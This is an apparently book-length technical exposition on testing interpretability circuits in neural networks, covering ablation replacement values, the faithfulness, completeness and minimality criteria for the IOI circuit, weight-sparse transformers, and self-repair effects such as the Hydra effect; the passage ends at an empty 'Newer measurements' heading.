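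Which word an experimenter changes can determine what they find. When Zhang and Nanda changed only the second "John" and used the logit difference, they detected one of the three Name Mover Heads. When they changed "Mary" and the first "John" instead, they found all three with almost all the techniques they tried. Neither result is an error, because the two changes trace different information. Zhang and Nanda suggest trying both changes.

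### Learning the replacement value

Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024), distinguish two ways a replacement can hurt a model. Deletion removes information about the current input. Spoofing inserts misleading information, which can make the model treat the input as a different one or put the model in a state that never occurred in training. A measure of a component's importance should count only the harm from deletion.

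Their method, optimal ablation, replaces the component's activation with whichever constant does the least harm:

a* = the value of a that minimises the average of L( M(x | do(A = a)), M(x) ) over inputs x

M(x) is the full model's output on input x, A is the component's activation, and L measures how far apart two outputs are. For circuits, Li and Janson use KL divergence for L. They find the constant a* by gradient descent, starting from the mean. Because a* is the same for every input, it carries no information about the current one.

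No replacement that is independent of the input can have a lower average loss than a*. Zero and mean ablation use constants, and a* is by definition the best constant. Resampling from a randomly chosen prompt uses a random value, so its expected loss is an average of the losses from different constants, which can't be lower than the loss from the best one. Any extra loss from these methods must come from spoofing.

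On IOI, the median head or MLP layer in GPT-2 small had a loss under optimal ablation that was 11.1% of its loss under zero ablation, 17.7% of that under resampling from a random prompt and 33.0% of that under mean ablation. The figure was 88.9% for resampling from a matched prompt with new names, which suggests that a well-chosen corrupted prompt avoids most of the spoofing for a single component. The gap between optimal ablation and matched resampling was wider for whole circuits. At 1,000 edges, the best circuit under optimal ablation had 32% lower loss than the best circuit under matched resampling.

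Li and Janson argue that their method, optimal ablation, also evaluates manually found circuits more fairly. Under optimal ablation, the best automatically found IOI circuit of the same size had 29% lower loss than the manual one. Under the other methods, circuits with fewer edges than the manual one had 84–85% lower loss. They reason that the manual circuit came from careful study and probably contains the important parts, so its poor scores probably reflect spoofing. This assumes that the manual circuit is mostly right, which is what a test should establish. Learned constants might also narrow the gap between good and bad circuits by compensating for what the bad ones leave out.

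The constants used in optimal ablation can't indicate whether "Mary" or "John" is right on a particular prompt, but they can raise the scores of all names. A circuit that passes under optimal ablation may therefore rely on the constants outside it for anything that stays the same across the task. The method suits claims about what differs from prompt to prompt, particularly where no matched prompt is available. It requires a new optimisation for each candidate circuit, so it can't be used directly with ACDC and EAP. Because the constants are fitted to data, a researcher should learn them on one set of prompts and score the circuit on another.

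### Token positions

A head has a separate output at every token position, so a circuit can include it at one position and exclude it at another. The IOI circuit includes the S-Inhibition Heads only at the final "to". To test this claim, an experimenter keeps the heads' ordinary output at "to" and overwrites it everywhere else. Keeping their ordinary output at every position tests only the weaker claim that these heads suffice.

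Position-specific tests require prompts that line up. If the second "John" is at position 10 in one template and position 12 in another, a mean for position 10 across both templates combines activations from tokens with different roles. Wang and colleagues avoided this by computing means separately for each template. When positions can't be lined up, or when the claim is that a component does the same thing at every position, it makes more sense to ablate at all positions, as Gao and colleagues did.

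Researchers should also specify which components an exception covers. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) tests circuits that track which objects are in which boxes. It replaces the outputs of heads outside the circuit with their means over 500 examples, at all tokens except essential ones such as the object and the box's label. As described, the procedure leaves those heads active at the essential tokens. A high score would then show that the model doesn't need them at other tokens, but they could still contribute at the essential ones.

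### One circuit under several procedures

Miller and colleagues measured how much these choices matter. They describe a procedure by six choices: the granularity, the type of component, the replacement value, the token positions, whether the experimenter destroys or restores the clean signal, and whether she does so in the circuit or its complement. In the seven earlier studies they compared, no two procedures were the same, and four of the six choices are enough to distinguish them all.

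| Subject of the study | Granularity | Component | Replacement | Positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender bias | Heads, neurons | Node | Another run | All |
| Factual recall | Layers | Node | Another run | Specific |
| IOI | Heads | Node for testing, path for finding | Mean | Specific |
| Automated search (ACDC) | Heads, MLPs | Edge | Another run | All |
| Python documentation | Heads | Node | Another run | All for testing, specific for finding |
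| Greater-than (continuing a range of years) | Heads, MLPs | Path | Another run | All |
| Athletes' sports | Heads, MLPs | Path | Another run | Specific |

In the original test of the IOI circuit, Wang and colleagues mean-ablated the nodes outside the circuit at specific positions, and 87% of the full model's logit difference remained. Miller and colleagues measured this percentage for the same circuit and task using different ablation procedures. Ablating edges instead of nodes raised the scores substantially. Resampling from sentences with three different names, instead of averaging over them, lowered the scores, although the difference was statistically significant only for nodes. Ablating at every position, without regard to the positions specified in the circuit, also lowered the scores. Some procedures gave scores above 100% and others below 0%, where a negative score means that the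 circuit prefers the wrong name.

An edge test at specific positions matches Wang and colleagues' claim most closely, and its median score was well over 100%. This means the circuit favours the right name more strongly than the full model does, whereas the 87% misleadingly makes it look slightly weaker. Miller and colleagues think the other scores would have made Wang and colleagues much less confident in the circuit and might have led them to include different edges.

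Scores also rose steadily with the number of prompts used to compute the mean. Wang and colleagues had used about seven per template, and an average of so few may still contain traces of particular names. Sentences with the names in the order "John and Mary … John" scored higher than those with "Mary and John … John", and the order of averaging also affected the result.

Even under a single procedure, the circuit's scores varied widely between prompts, with the middle half spanning as much as 50 percentage points. So on many prompts the circuit didn't behave like the model, even though it came close on average. Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst case as well as the average.

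They also tested a circuit for completing Python documentation strings in a small four-layer model. The researchers who found it had specified token positions but ignored them when testing the circuit. Taking the positions into account lowered the scores sharply, which suggests that the model does important computation at positions outside the circuit. Ablating edges with means gave much better scores than ablating them with resampling.

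Results in newer models are also sensitive to the replacement method. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) evaluates its circuits by resampling from corrupted prompts and checks some of them with mean ablation. Under mean ablation, its documentation-string circuits in two small language models, Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B, scored 0.00, while one in Llama-3.2-1B still scored 0.92. This pattern is consistent with greater sensitivity when a larger share of the edges is ablated. Mean ablation was the harsher test for two of these models, but resampling was harsher for the IOI circuit, so a researcher can't assume that one method is always stricter.

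### Two correct circuits for one program

In a trained network, nobody knows the true circuit, so it is hard to tell whether a change in score means that one test is wrong. Miller and colleagues therefore turned to a network whose algorithm is known. Tracr is a compiler that converts a short program into the weights of a transformer, without any training. The program they used, X-Proportion, calculates what fraction of the characters so far are "x". For the input

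y, x, z, x, w

the outputs are 0, 1/2, 1/3, 2/4 and 2/5.

The compiled network has two layers, but it doesn't use the first attention layer or the second MLP. The remaining parts are the input, the first MLP, the attention head in the second layer (called Attn 1.0) and the output. One edge runs directly from the input to Attn 1.0. The input contains the characters and their positions, but the network uses only the positions from this edge.

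Now take the corrupted input

z, w, w, y, x

and resample the edge. The characters change, but the third position is still the third position. Attn 1.0 receives exactly the position information it had before, so the output remains correct. An edge that can be replaced without any effect doesn't belong in the circuit. With zero ablation, the position information disappears and the output changes, so the edge does belong in the circuit.

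Conmy and colleagues tested three automated search methods against the circuit for zero ablation, which they treated as the correct one. All three methods used or approximated resampling, and none fully recovered that circuit. Miller and colleagues adapted two of the methods to work on edges and compared all three with the circuit for resampling. Each method recovered it perfectly, so the methods had only appeared to fail because they were tested against the circuit for a different kind of ablation.

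The network does use position, so a circuit without this edge is incomplete if it is meant to include everything needed to compute the fraction. But if the circuit is meant to explain how the network responds to different characters, position is part of the background and the edge can be left out. The choice of ablation therefore partly defines the task. Miller and colleagues apply this to IOI. A researcher who wants the circuit to include the mechanism that decides to output a name should use zero ablation, and one who takes that decision as given and wants to know how the model chooses the name should use mean ablation.

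Li and Janson seem to disagree, since they present optimal ablation as the single best method. They derive it by asking how well the model could perform on a given set of inputs without a component's information about the current input. They prove that optimal ablation answers this question better than other methods, but not that every circuit claim is about this question.

### Replacement values that give away the answer

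A replacement can also preserve the information that the experimenter meant to remove. Dhawan found this in flyvis, a model that estimates the direction and speed of moving stripes from short clips. Dhawan kept a small set of connections, ablated the rest, and counted how many of eight clips still produced roughly the full model's output. For a clip to count, the output's direction had to be within 45 degrees of the full model's, its strength between half and twice the full model's, and the overall activity below a set limit. A set of connections passed if at least six clips counted.

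Dhawan searched step by step for sets of connections that passed when the other connections were ablated. With the ablated signals set to zero, the search found no passing set of up to 60 connections in any of ten models. Dhawan then replaced the signal in each ablated connection with its average over time on the same clip, and 16 of 20 searches succeeded, with a median of 4.5 connections. Only 3 of those 16 sets contained any path from the model's light-sensing cells to the part that reads out the motion, so the connections kept in the other 13 could not have carried the stimulus to the output.

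The replacement values contained information about the direction of motion. They were averages over time, and a connection's average signal is different for a clip of stripes moving right than for a clip of stripes moving left. Averaging removes the moment-to-moment changes in the signal, but the result still depends on which clip was shown.

Dhawan's remedy is to compute the averages from other clips, so tests on stripes moving at 0 degrees used averages from six clips with motion at 90, 180 and 270 degrees. The leak was much harder to notice when Dhawan ablated one connection at a time, and about 16 of the 20 most important connections were the same under both kinds of average. A single leaking connection makes little difference, but hundreds of leaks add up when a test replaces nearly all of the 604 connections. The missing paths are much stronger evidence that the small sets were false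 positives than the failure under zero ablation is. That failure doesn't prove that no small circuit exists, since zeros can disrupt the network and a step-by-step search can miss good combinations.

A language model experiment would have the same problem if a researcher replaced a head's output with its average over the positions of the same sentence, because that average could still contain information about "Mary". Resampling from a matched prompt also leaks information, since the prompts share most of their words, but this is harmless if the shared words don't reveal the answer. A corrupted IOI sentence with three new names keeps the store and the drink but not the name to be predicted.

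### Choosing and reporting a procedure

The claim being tested should determine which units to replace. If it lists edges, the test should ablate all other edges, and if it specifies token positions, the test should treat each position separately. Activations from a matched prompt are a good default replacement when the claim is about how the model distinguishes two cases. A mean over varied prompts is better when a single corrupted prompt would push the model towards a particular wrong answer, and optimal ablation is useful when no matched prompt exists. Zero ablation fits claims that include a component's constant contribution. Before running the test, the researcher should write down what the replacement removes and what it keeps.

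A researcher should compute replacement means and learned constants from prompts that she doesn't use for scoring. She should also check that the circuit contains a path from the input to the output. If she uses random replacements, she can follow *Conditional Co-Ablation*, which draws a value once for each head and uses it in both runs it compares, so that a difference between the runs doesn't come from the draw.

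The search for a circuit should use the same kind of ablation as its test. In flyvis, Dhawan compared EAP's estimates of each connection's effect with the effects measured by substituting averages from other clips. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orderings, was 0.872 when the estimates used the same averages and 0.126 when they used zeros. Both versions still identified the most important connections well, so the mismatch mostly affects the estimated sizes of the effects.

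The main test is worth repeating with a second replacement value. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, for example, repeats its zero-ablation experiments with mean ablation. A circuit that passes both tests supports a broader claim. If it passes only one, the researcher can often explain the difference by comparing what the two values preserve, and should narrow the claim accordingly.

A report should describe the test in enough detail for someone else to repeat it, because a result such as "the circuit recovers 87% of performance" is hard to interpret without those details. For IOI, the description could read: "We kept the circuit's edges at their specified token positions and replaced all other edges between heads with their means over 100 sentences with three different names, computed separately for each template and position. We left the MLP layers active." The report would then give the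 score and its spread across prompts.

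## Running the circuit alone, removing it, and trimming it

Once a researcher has chosen a replacement value and a score, she can run the circuit alone to see whether it is sufficient for the behaviour, and remove it from the full model to see whether it is necessary. But a circuit can pass both tests and still lack a component the model uses, or contain one that does nothing. In 2022, Wang and colleagues therefore judged their IOI circuit by its faithfulness, completeness and minimality. Researchers still use these three criteria, although the IOI circuit didn't fully meet them.

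### The definitions

Let F(C) be the mean logit difference when circuit C runs with everything outside it ablated, and let F(M) be the mean logit difference of the full model M. C \ K is the circuit without the nodes in a set K, and M \ K is the full model with only the nodes in K ablated.

- Faithfulness: |F(M) − F(C)| is small.
- Completeness: |F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)| is small for every subset K of C.
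- Minimality: for every node v in C, there is a subset K of C \ {v} for which |F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)| is large.

Faithfulness here is the gap between the circuit's score and the model's, so its ideal value is 0, not 1 as in the normalised version. Completeness compares the two again after the experimenter has removed the same nodes from both. Minimality requires that removing each node in the circuit changes the circuit's score for at least one choice of other nodes already removed.

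A made-up network shows what completeness adds. Its logit difference is

4 · a · max(b, c)

where each component is 1 when active and 0 when ablated. The network needs a, and it needs either b or c. The claimed circuit is {a, b}.

| Removed from both (K) | Circuit {a, b} | Full model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| a | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| b | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| a and b | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The faithfulness test removes nothing, and the necessity test removes both a and b. The circuit passes both tests even though it lacks c, which can replace b. Only removing b alone reveals this omission. The completeness score in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* covers only the removal of the whole circuit, so it would not detect the omission.

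Adding c makes the circuit complete. Removing b from {a, b, c} doesn't change the score, because c compensates. But if c has already been removed as part of K, removing b lowers the score from 4 to 0, so b meets the minimality criterion, and c meets it in the same way. If the test didn't allow a choice of K, it would reject both b and c, even though the network fails when both are removed.

### Searching for sets that expose a gap

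Completeness is the hardest criterion to establish. Faithfulness takes a single comparison, and minimality takes one suitable K per node, or 26 for the 26 heads of the IOI circuit. But completeness must hold for every subset K, and 26 heads have 2²⁶ subsets, or about 67 million. Testing them all would mean running both the circuit and the model on many prompts for each subset, so in practice researchers can only look for counterexamples. One K with a large gap proves the circuit incomplete, but finding none doesn't prove it complete, because almost all subsets remain untested.

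Wang and colleagues searched in three ways: they drew ten subsets at random, removed whole classes of heads, such as all the Name Mover Heads, and built sets greedily. For the greedy search, they started with an empty K, drew ten random heads from the circuit, added the one that made the most difference, and repeated. They ran this search ten times and kept the five sets with the largest gaps.

When the IOI circuit ran alone, its logit difference was 0.46 below the full model's 3.56, so it recovered the 87% quoted earlier. Removing random subsets or whole classes of heads from both the circuit and the model left only small gaps between the two, which suggested that the circuit was complete. But the greedy search found small sets of heads whose removal left gaps of up to 3.09. That gap is also 87% of 3.56, but it is evidence that the circuit is incomplete.

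One of the greedy sets consists of two Name Mover Heads (9.6 and 9.9), two Induction Heads (5.5 and 5.8) and a Previous Token Head (2.2). Another contains a Negative Name Mover Head (10.7), an Induction Head (5.5) and both Previous Token Heads. Because the sets mix heads from several classes, they show that the circuit is incomplete but not what is missing. Wang and colleagues left that question to future work.

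"Interpretability in the Wild" also compares its circuit with a simpler one of 13 heads, which leaves out the Backup and Negative Name Mover Heads and keeps only two of the Induction Heads and two of the Duplicate Token Heads.

| Test | 26-head circuit | 13-head circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Gap when run alone | 0.46 | 0.1 |
| Random subsets and whole classes | Small gaps | Model scores much higher than circuit |
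| Greedy search | Gaps up to 3.09 | Similarly large gaps |

The simpler circuit scores better on faithfulness, but removing whole classes of heads shows why that isn't enough to prefer it. The full model loses only 5% of its logit difference without the Name Mover Heads because backup heads take over, and the 13-head circuit has no backup heads. The greedy search, however, found similar gaps in both circuits, so the evidence that the larger circuit is more complete comes only from the easier tests. In 2026, *Conditional Co-Ablation* reported that adding backup heads to an IOI circuit without them cut its incompleteness score from 0.47 to 0.24.

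### How much each head contributes

To test minimality, Wang and colleagues had to find a suitable K for each head. Usually they removed the other heads of the same class. The table shows some of their results.

| Head | Class | Already removed (K) | Score before removing the head | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Duplicate Token | 0.10, 3.0 | 1.90 | 0.60 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | 2.12 | 0.97 |
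| 10.7 | Negative Name Mover | 11.10 | 3.13 | 4.07 |
| 7.3 | S-Inhibition | 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| 9.6 | Name Mover | 9.9, 10.0 | 1.91 | 2.11 |
| 9.0 | Backup Name Mover | Other name movers and negative heads | 0.45 | 0.41 |

Every head in the circuit changed the score, from 1% of the full model's 3.56 for head 9.0 to 37% for head 0.1. A significance test would be needed to tell whether a change as small as 1% is more than sampling error.

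A change in either direction also meets the criterion. Head 9.6 passes even though it is supposed to help write the right answer and removing it after the other two Name Mover Heads raised the score. Passing therefore shows that a head affects the result in some situation, but not that it does the job the circuit's description gives it.

### Circuits that do more than the model

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) applies the three criteria to Qwen3-4B, a larger language model. The prompt contains sentences with arbitrary labels, such as "foo" for pleasant experiences and "bar" for complaints, and the model has to label a new sentence. The score is the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one. The full model scored 1.14 with rare words as labels and 0.55 with symbols.

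The test kept the outputs of 79 of the model's 1,152 heads and replaced those of the others with values from another prompt. It replaced them only at the last position, so it covers how the model retrieves the answer but not how the model stored the examples.

| Heads kept | Change with rare-word labels | Change with symbol labels |
|---|---|---|
| 79 in the circuit | −0.47 | −0.28 |
| Random set of similar size from the same layers | −0.98 | −0.65 |
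| 189 in an enlarged circuit | +1.26 | +0.89 |

Gao and Gao conclude from the last row that the circuit is complete within the layers where the mechanism lies. But by Wang and colleagues' definition, the enlarged circuit is less faithful than the small one, because its score is further from the model's. Its score overshoots the model's because the late heads it leaves out mostly work against the right answer. The model uses those heads too, so a complete circuit must include them.

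To test minimality, Gao and Gao removed heads one at a time from the intact model, and no single removal lowered the score by more than 0.14. But removing 20 of the heads that look up the matching label lowered it by 0.74, while removing 20 random heads had almost no effect. They did not run the conditional test, which removes a head after others are already gone. Their results show that the work is spread over many heads, but do not show whether all 189 are needed.

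Overshooting can be especially misleading on inputs where the behaviour should be absent. In *Retrieval and competition*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) studied ESM2-8M, a small model that predicts missing amino acids in proteins. Most proteins begin with the amino acid methionine, and the model predicts methionine when the first position is hidden. The circuit for this behaviour, run alone, predicted methionine there more strongly than the full model did. Testing only first positions would have missed that the circuit also predicted methionine at 41% of the later positions tested, compared with 0% for the full model. In the full model, other components outweigh the circuit's signal at those positions.

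The smallest circuit they found also depended on where they ablated. When they ablated components only at the hidden position, two attention heads formed its core. The most common minimal set when they ablated at every position was three early MLP layers and the last attention layer. The last attention layer reads a representation of a start token that the MLP layers prepare, and ablating only at the hidden position left that preparation intact.

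### Why removal alone is a weak test

Faithfulness shows what a circuit can do, but Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out that it doesn't show how much the intact model depends on that circuit. A removal test checks this dependence directly, and circuits often pass it. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* removed 75 circuits for its copying task from Pythia language models. Accuracy fell to 0.0% in 69 cases and to 0.44% in the other six.

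However, removing a small part of a circuit can be enough to destroy the behaviour. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) studied how four models represent animacy. Ablating only the 20 highest-ranked edges brought faithfulness below 0.1 in all four, although the circuits sufficient for the behaviour were often large. A proposed circuit can therefore pass a removal test even if it is missing most of the full circuit's edges.

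Wu and Barez found that a circuit's complement scored low whichever search method produced the circuit, even though the circuits themselves differed in faithfulness. In some cases both the circuit and its complement scored low, because neither could produce the behaviour alone. A failed removal test is often more informative than a passed one, because if the behaviour survives, something outside the circuit must be able to produce it.

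### Weight-sparse transformers

Wang and colleagues assembled their circuit by hand and then checked whether each head was needed. In November 2025, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI published a method that finds a circuit by trimming. They trained small transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

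They then wrote 20 tasks in which the model must choose between two continuations. In one, the model has to follow a variable's name with ".add" if the code defined the variable as a set, and with "+=" if the code defined it as a string.

To find a circuit, Gao and colleagues gave every node a switch. A node that is off stays at its mean activation over the training text, at all token positions. Gradient descent adjusted the switches to reduce both the task loss and the number of nodes left on. The researchers then chose the number of nodes at which the loss reached a target, normally 0.15, which would correspond to a probability of 86% for the right token if the loss were the same on every prompt. Because the pruned models were often poorly calibrated, the researchers also fitted a scale and a shift to the final logits, but they say it is unclear whether this is principled.

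Gao and colleagues' circuits were roughly sixteen times smaller than circuits from ordinary (dense) models at any given target loss. To test whether a circuit was necessary, they ablated its nodes and left the rest of the network intact. Task performance became much worse, and slightly more so for larger circuits.

Gao and colleagues preferred mean ablation to patching between paired prompts because it gave more complete circuits. In the set-or-string task, the two prompts in a pair use the same variable name and differ only in how the code defines the variable. The model has to copy the name to find the definition, but the nodes that copy it have the same activations in both prompts, so a search based on patching leaves them out. Replacing their activations with the mean over the training text removes the name, so a search based on mean ablation keeps these nodes. In early experiments, patching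 made it much easier to get good scores, but they found the resulting circuits unsatisfying.

They concede that mean ablation is still a lenient test. A stricter one would replace each supposedly irrelevant node with any value it takes on the training text, and in their early results this test was much harder to pass.

One circuit also made it possible to predict the model's mistakes on new inputs. Its task is to close a Python list with one bracket if the list is flat and two if it is nested. The circuit has 7 nodes and 4 edges. One attention head averages an open-bracket signal over all tokens so far, and another checks whether that average is high enough to indicate a nested list.

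The circuit's weakness is that it uses an average, which depends on length. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 from one bracket among 10. Gao and colleagues therefore expected the model to close long nested lists with only one bracket, and the unpruned model did. They also expected unmatched open brackets in a comment to make it close a flat list with two brackets, and it did. Long lists also misled dense models of similar ability. These results are stronger evidence for the bracket circuit than its low loss is, because the pruning never optimised for them.

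### Small circuits that the model may not use

The pruning rewards correct answers rather than agreement with the full model, so it could find a circuit that solves the task in a way the model doesn't. *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a February 2026 replication on simple English tasks, gives evidence of this, though it mostly confirms that sparse models have smaller circuits. It also reports pruning a model on a nonsense task, in which the next word should be "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The real task, choosing between "he" and "she", took about 10 nodes.

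Even circuits for real tasks could differ from the full model. In one pronoun circuit, an attention head gave equal weight to every token, whereas in the full model it attended strongly to the name. Many of the circuits pruned on a simplified IOI task, using sentences with one man's and one woman's name, failed completely when both names had the same gender, although the full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81.

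These experiments mostly used zero ablation because it gave smaller circuits than mean ablation. They therefore don't refute the OpenAI circuits, and the author thinks mean ablation might have given more faithful circuits.

Normalisation may explain part of the problem. The network rescales the residual stream to a standard size before applying the final matrix. When most nodes are off, the stream is smaller, so the rescaling magnifies what remains. A few nodes that push only weakly towards the right answer can then determine the output. When the author held the rescaling at the full model's values, the circuits needed for the same loss became much larger.

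A commenter on the replication offers another explanation. With many nodes to choose from, a search can ablate a set whose effects cancel out in a way that produces the right answer. The commenter suggests ablating random or deliberately unfavourable subsets of the nodes outside the circuit, so that the result doesn't depend on one convenient combination.

### Minimality depends on how finely the network is divided

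Nodes that cancel each other out are also a problem for the minimality criterion. Niels and Iván, participants in a research training programme in the winter of 2023–24, describe a made-up network whose output is the sum of three nodes. Node A does the whole task. The other two always output +1 and −1, so together they add nothing. The score is 1 if the sum is right and 0 if it isn't. A researcher could also treat the +1 and −1 nodes as a single node, O.

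| Division of the network | Node removed | Score after removal |
|---|---|---|
| A, +1, −1 | A | 0 |
| A, +1, −1 | +1 | 0 |
| A, +1, −1 | −1 | 0 |
| A, O | A | 0 |
| A, O | O | 1 |

With O as one node, the full network is not minimal, because removing O never matters. If O is split in two, the same network is minimal, because removing just one half makes the sum wrong. This is surprising, because one would expect a finer division to reveal more parts that can be removed. The circuit {A} also passes all three tests, so a circuit can pass them without being the smallest that does.

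Completeness can be just as strange. The circuit {A, +1} counts as incomplete because it gives the wrong sum, even though nothing is missing from it, and the researcher can make it complete by removing the +1 node.

This objection probably matters more for weight-sparse circuits than for the IOI circuit, because single neurons and channels are much smaller units than heads. Niels and Iván recommend testing the removal of whole subsets as well as single nodes. The +1 and −1 nodes then fail the test as a pair, regardless of which other nodes have already been removed.

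Genuine backups would still pass such a test if K can vary. In the IOI experiments, once the three Name Mover Heads were gone, removing six of the Backup Name Mover Heads one after another lowered the circuit's score from 2.11 to 0.81. But the number of groups grows as quickly as the number of sets K in the completeness test, so a researcher would again have to search for revealing cases. The search could sensibly start with groups whose members push the output in opposite directions, such as Name Mover and Negative Name Mover Heads.

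## When other parts of the network make up for a removal

In the IOI task, the three Name Mover Heads write the correct name to the output. When a researcher ablates them, the Backup Name Mover Heads take over, so the claim that the Name Mover Heads do this can fail a removal test even though it is true.

Wang and colleagues found the backup heads by ablating the Name Mover Heads and then repeating their search for heads that directly affect the logits. They kept the eight heads with the largest effects. In an ordinary run, four of these resemble the Name Mover Heads, two copy both names equally, and two copy the subject, which is the wrong answer.

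The two Negative Name Mover Heads, whose removal raises the logit difference, can also hide the importance of other heads. Callum McDougall and colleagues showed in 2023 that one head in GPT-2 small suppresses whatever token the model is about to predict. Removing the heads that promote "Mary" leaves such a head with less to suppress. The logit difference can therefore stay high both because backup heads add to it and because negative heads subtract less from it.

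### OR, AND and ADDER

A small calculation shows why removing components one at a time can miss important ones. Suppose components A and B each have the value 1 in a clean run and 0 in a corrupted run. In all three cases below, the output is 1 when both have their clean values and 0 when both have their corrupted values.

| Case | Output | Loss from removing one input in a clean run | Gain from restoring one input in a corrupted run |
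|---|---|---|---|
| OR | min(1, A + B) | 0 | 1 |
| AND | A × B | 1 | 0 |
| ADDER | (A + B) / 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A researcher who only removes inputs (noising) will miss both OR inputs, and one who only restores them (denoising) will miss both AND inputs. She can find ADDER inputs with either method. She needs both methods to find every input, and comparing the results also shows her how the inputs combine.

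The same problem affects tests of a finished circuit. In the OR case, a circuit that contains A but wrongly leaves out B scores 1 when run alone, so it looks sufficient. But removing it leaves the output at 1, because B is still there. In the AND case, the incomplete circuit scores 0 when run alone, but removing it destroys the behaviour, so it looks necessary.

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) built the AND, OR and ADDER cases into a one-layer toy transformer and ran three search methods on it: ACDC, Edge Pruning and EAP. With noising, all three methods found both inputs in the AND and ADDER cases. In the OR case, ACDC removed one input permanently because the output didn't change. Removing the other input then destroyed the output, so ACDC kept whichever input it tested second. Edge Pruning also kept only one input, and which one depended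 on its starting values. EAP found neither, because it estimates each edge's effect with all other edges intact. Denoising reversed the results for OR and AND.

Chen and colleagues therefore run each search in both directions and combine the results. They label an edge AND if only noising finds it, OR if only denoising finds it, and ADDER if both do. They tested this on GPT-2 small with IOI, the greater-than task and a grammatical agreement task, using circuits of 100 to 5,000 edges. Removing a combined circuit hurt task performance more than removing a circuit of the same size found by noising alone, and the difference was largest for circuits found with EAP.

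The combined circuits also varied less between random seeds. For IOI circuits of 1,000 edges found with Edge Pruning, two noising circuits from different seeds differed by about 90 more edges, on average, than two combined circuits did. The gap was about 22 edges for ACDC and 5 for EAP. When run alone, the combined circuits matched the full model about as well as the noising circuits did, except with EAP, where they were clearly better. Circuits found by denoising alone were the least faithful.

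The labels also fit what researchers already knew about the IOI heads. In the circuits that ACDC found, the inputs of an OR case nearly always came from heads with the same role, such as several Induction Heads that feed one S-Inhibition Head. The inputs of an AND case usually came from heads with different roles.

However, the labels are reliable only if the two searches return similar numbers of edges. If one returns many more, the method mislabels some ADDER edges as AND or OR. Chen and colleagues also tested completeness only by removing the whole circuit, which is the easier version of the test. None of the three cases covers a component that lowers the output, as a Negative Name Mover Head does.

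### Backups that are inactive in an ordinary run

The OR case isn't quite right for the Backup Name Mover Heads either. Both OR inputs have their full value in a clean run, whereas these heads normally do little. A closer model has a main component A and a backup B, with

output = A + B, where B = max(0, s − A)

Here s is 1 if the prompt contains the information needed for the answer, and 0 otherwise.

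| Run | A | B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Clean, A removed | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Clean, B removed | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Clean, both removed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Corrupted | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Corrupted, A restored | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Corrupted, B restored | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Denoising finds A but not B, because B's clean value is 0 and restoring it changes nothing. Removing only A or only B reveals neither component. The backup shows up only when the experimenter removes both, so combining noising with denoising isn't enough to find it.

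### How much of the damage a network repairs

Researchers measure this compensation by comparing two effects of the same ablation. The total effect is the change in the output when everything downstream recomputes. The direct effect is the change in the output when all other components keep their clean values, so only the ablated component's own addition to the residual stream changes. In the model above, removing A has a direct effect of −1 and a total effect of 0.

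In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues made this comparison in a version of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla language model with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers. They used 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport an athlete plays. For each prompt, they replaced the output of one attention or MLP layer with its output on other prompts and measured the logit of the model's top answer. For most prompts and layers, the total loss was smaller than the direct loss, although they had expected it to be at least as large because damage could spread to later layers.

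To find out why, McGrath and colleagues compared the direct effect of every later layer before and after the ablation. In some cases, a later attention layer contributed more after it. They named this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grows new heads. Late MLP layers normally lower the logit of the top answer, and after the ablation they lowered it less. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

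Wang and colleagues guessed that backups come from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network. But DeepMind trained this model without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied single attention heads instead of whole layers, and used ordinary text instead of one task. They measured self-repair as

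self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

For example, if a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct next token, and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. In models from several families, many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, but on average it was incomplete. It varied widely from token to token, and on some tokens it exceeded the head's original contribution, so ablating the head raised the correct token's logit.

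Part of the repair involves no backup component at all. It comes from the final rescaling of the residual stream, which magnifies what remains when an ablation makes the stream smaller. Removing a head has this effect if its output points the same way as the rest of the stream. If the network divides the stream by S before the ablation and by S′ after it, and no other component changes, the result is

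change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

If the original logit is 10, the direct effect changes by −0.5 and the ratio S/S′ is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31. The 2% change in scale offsets more than a third of the loss. On the tokens where a head mattered most, Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation made up for about 30% of its direct effect on average. They treat this figure as rough because they had to cap extreme values. Zero ablation tends to change the scale most. For one head in Pythia-160M, it magnified the remaining stream on every token they examined, while resample ablation did so on 91% of tokens.

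They also traced some of the repair to individual MLP neurons that normally cancel part of a head's output. If a head adds 1 to a logit and such a neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. The neurons responsible differed between prompts. In one experiment, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors to the repair on more than 16% of the tokens. A list of the backups for one prompt may therefore be wrong for another.

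### Newer measurements

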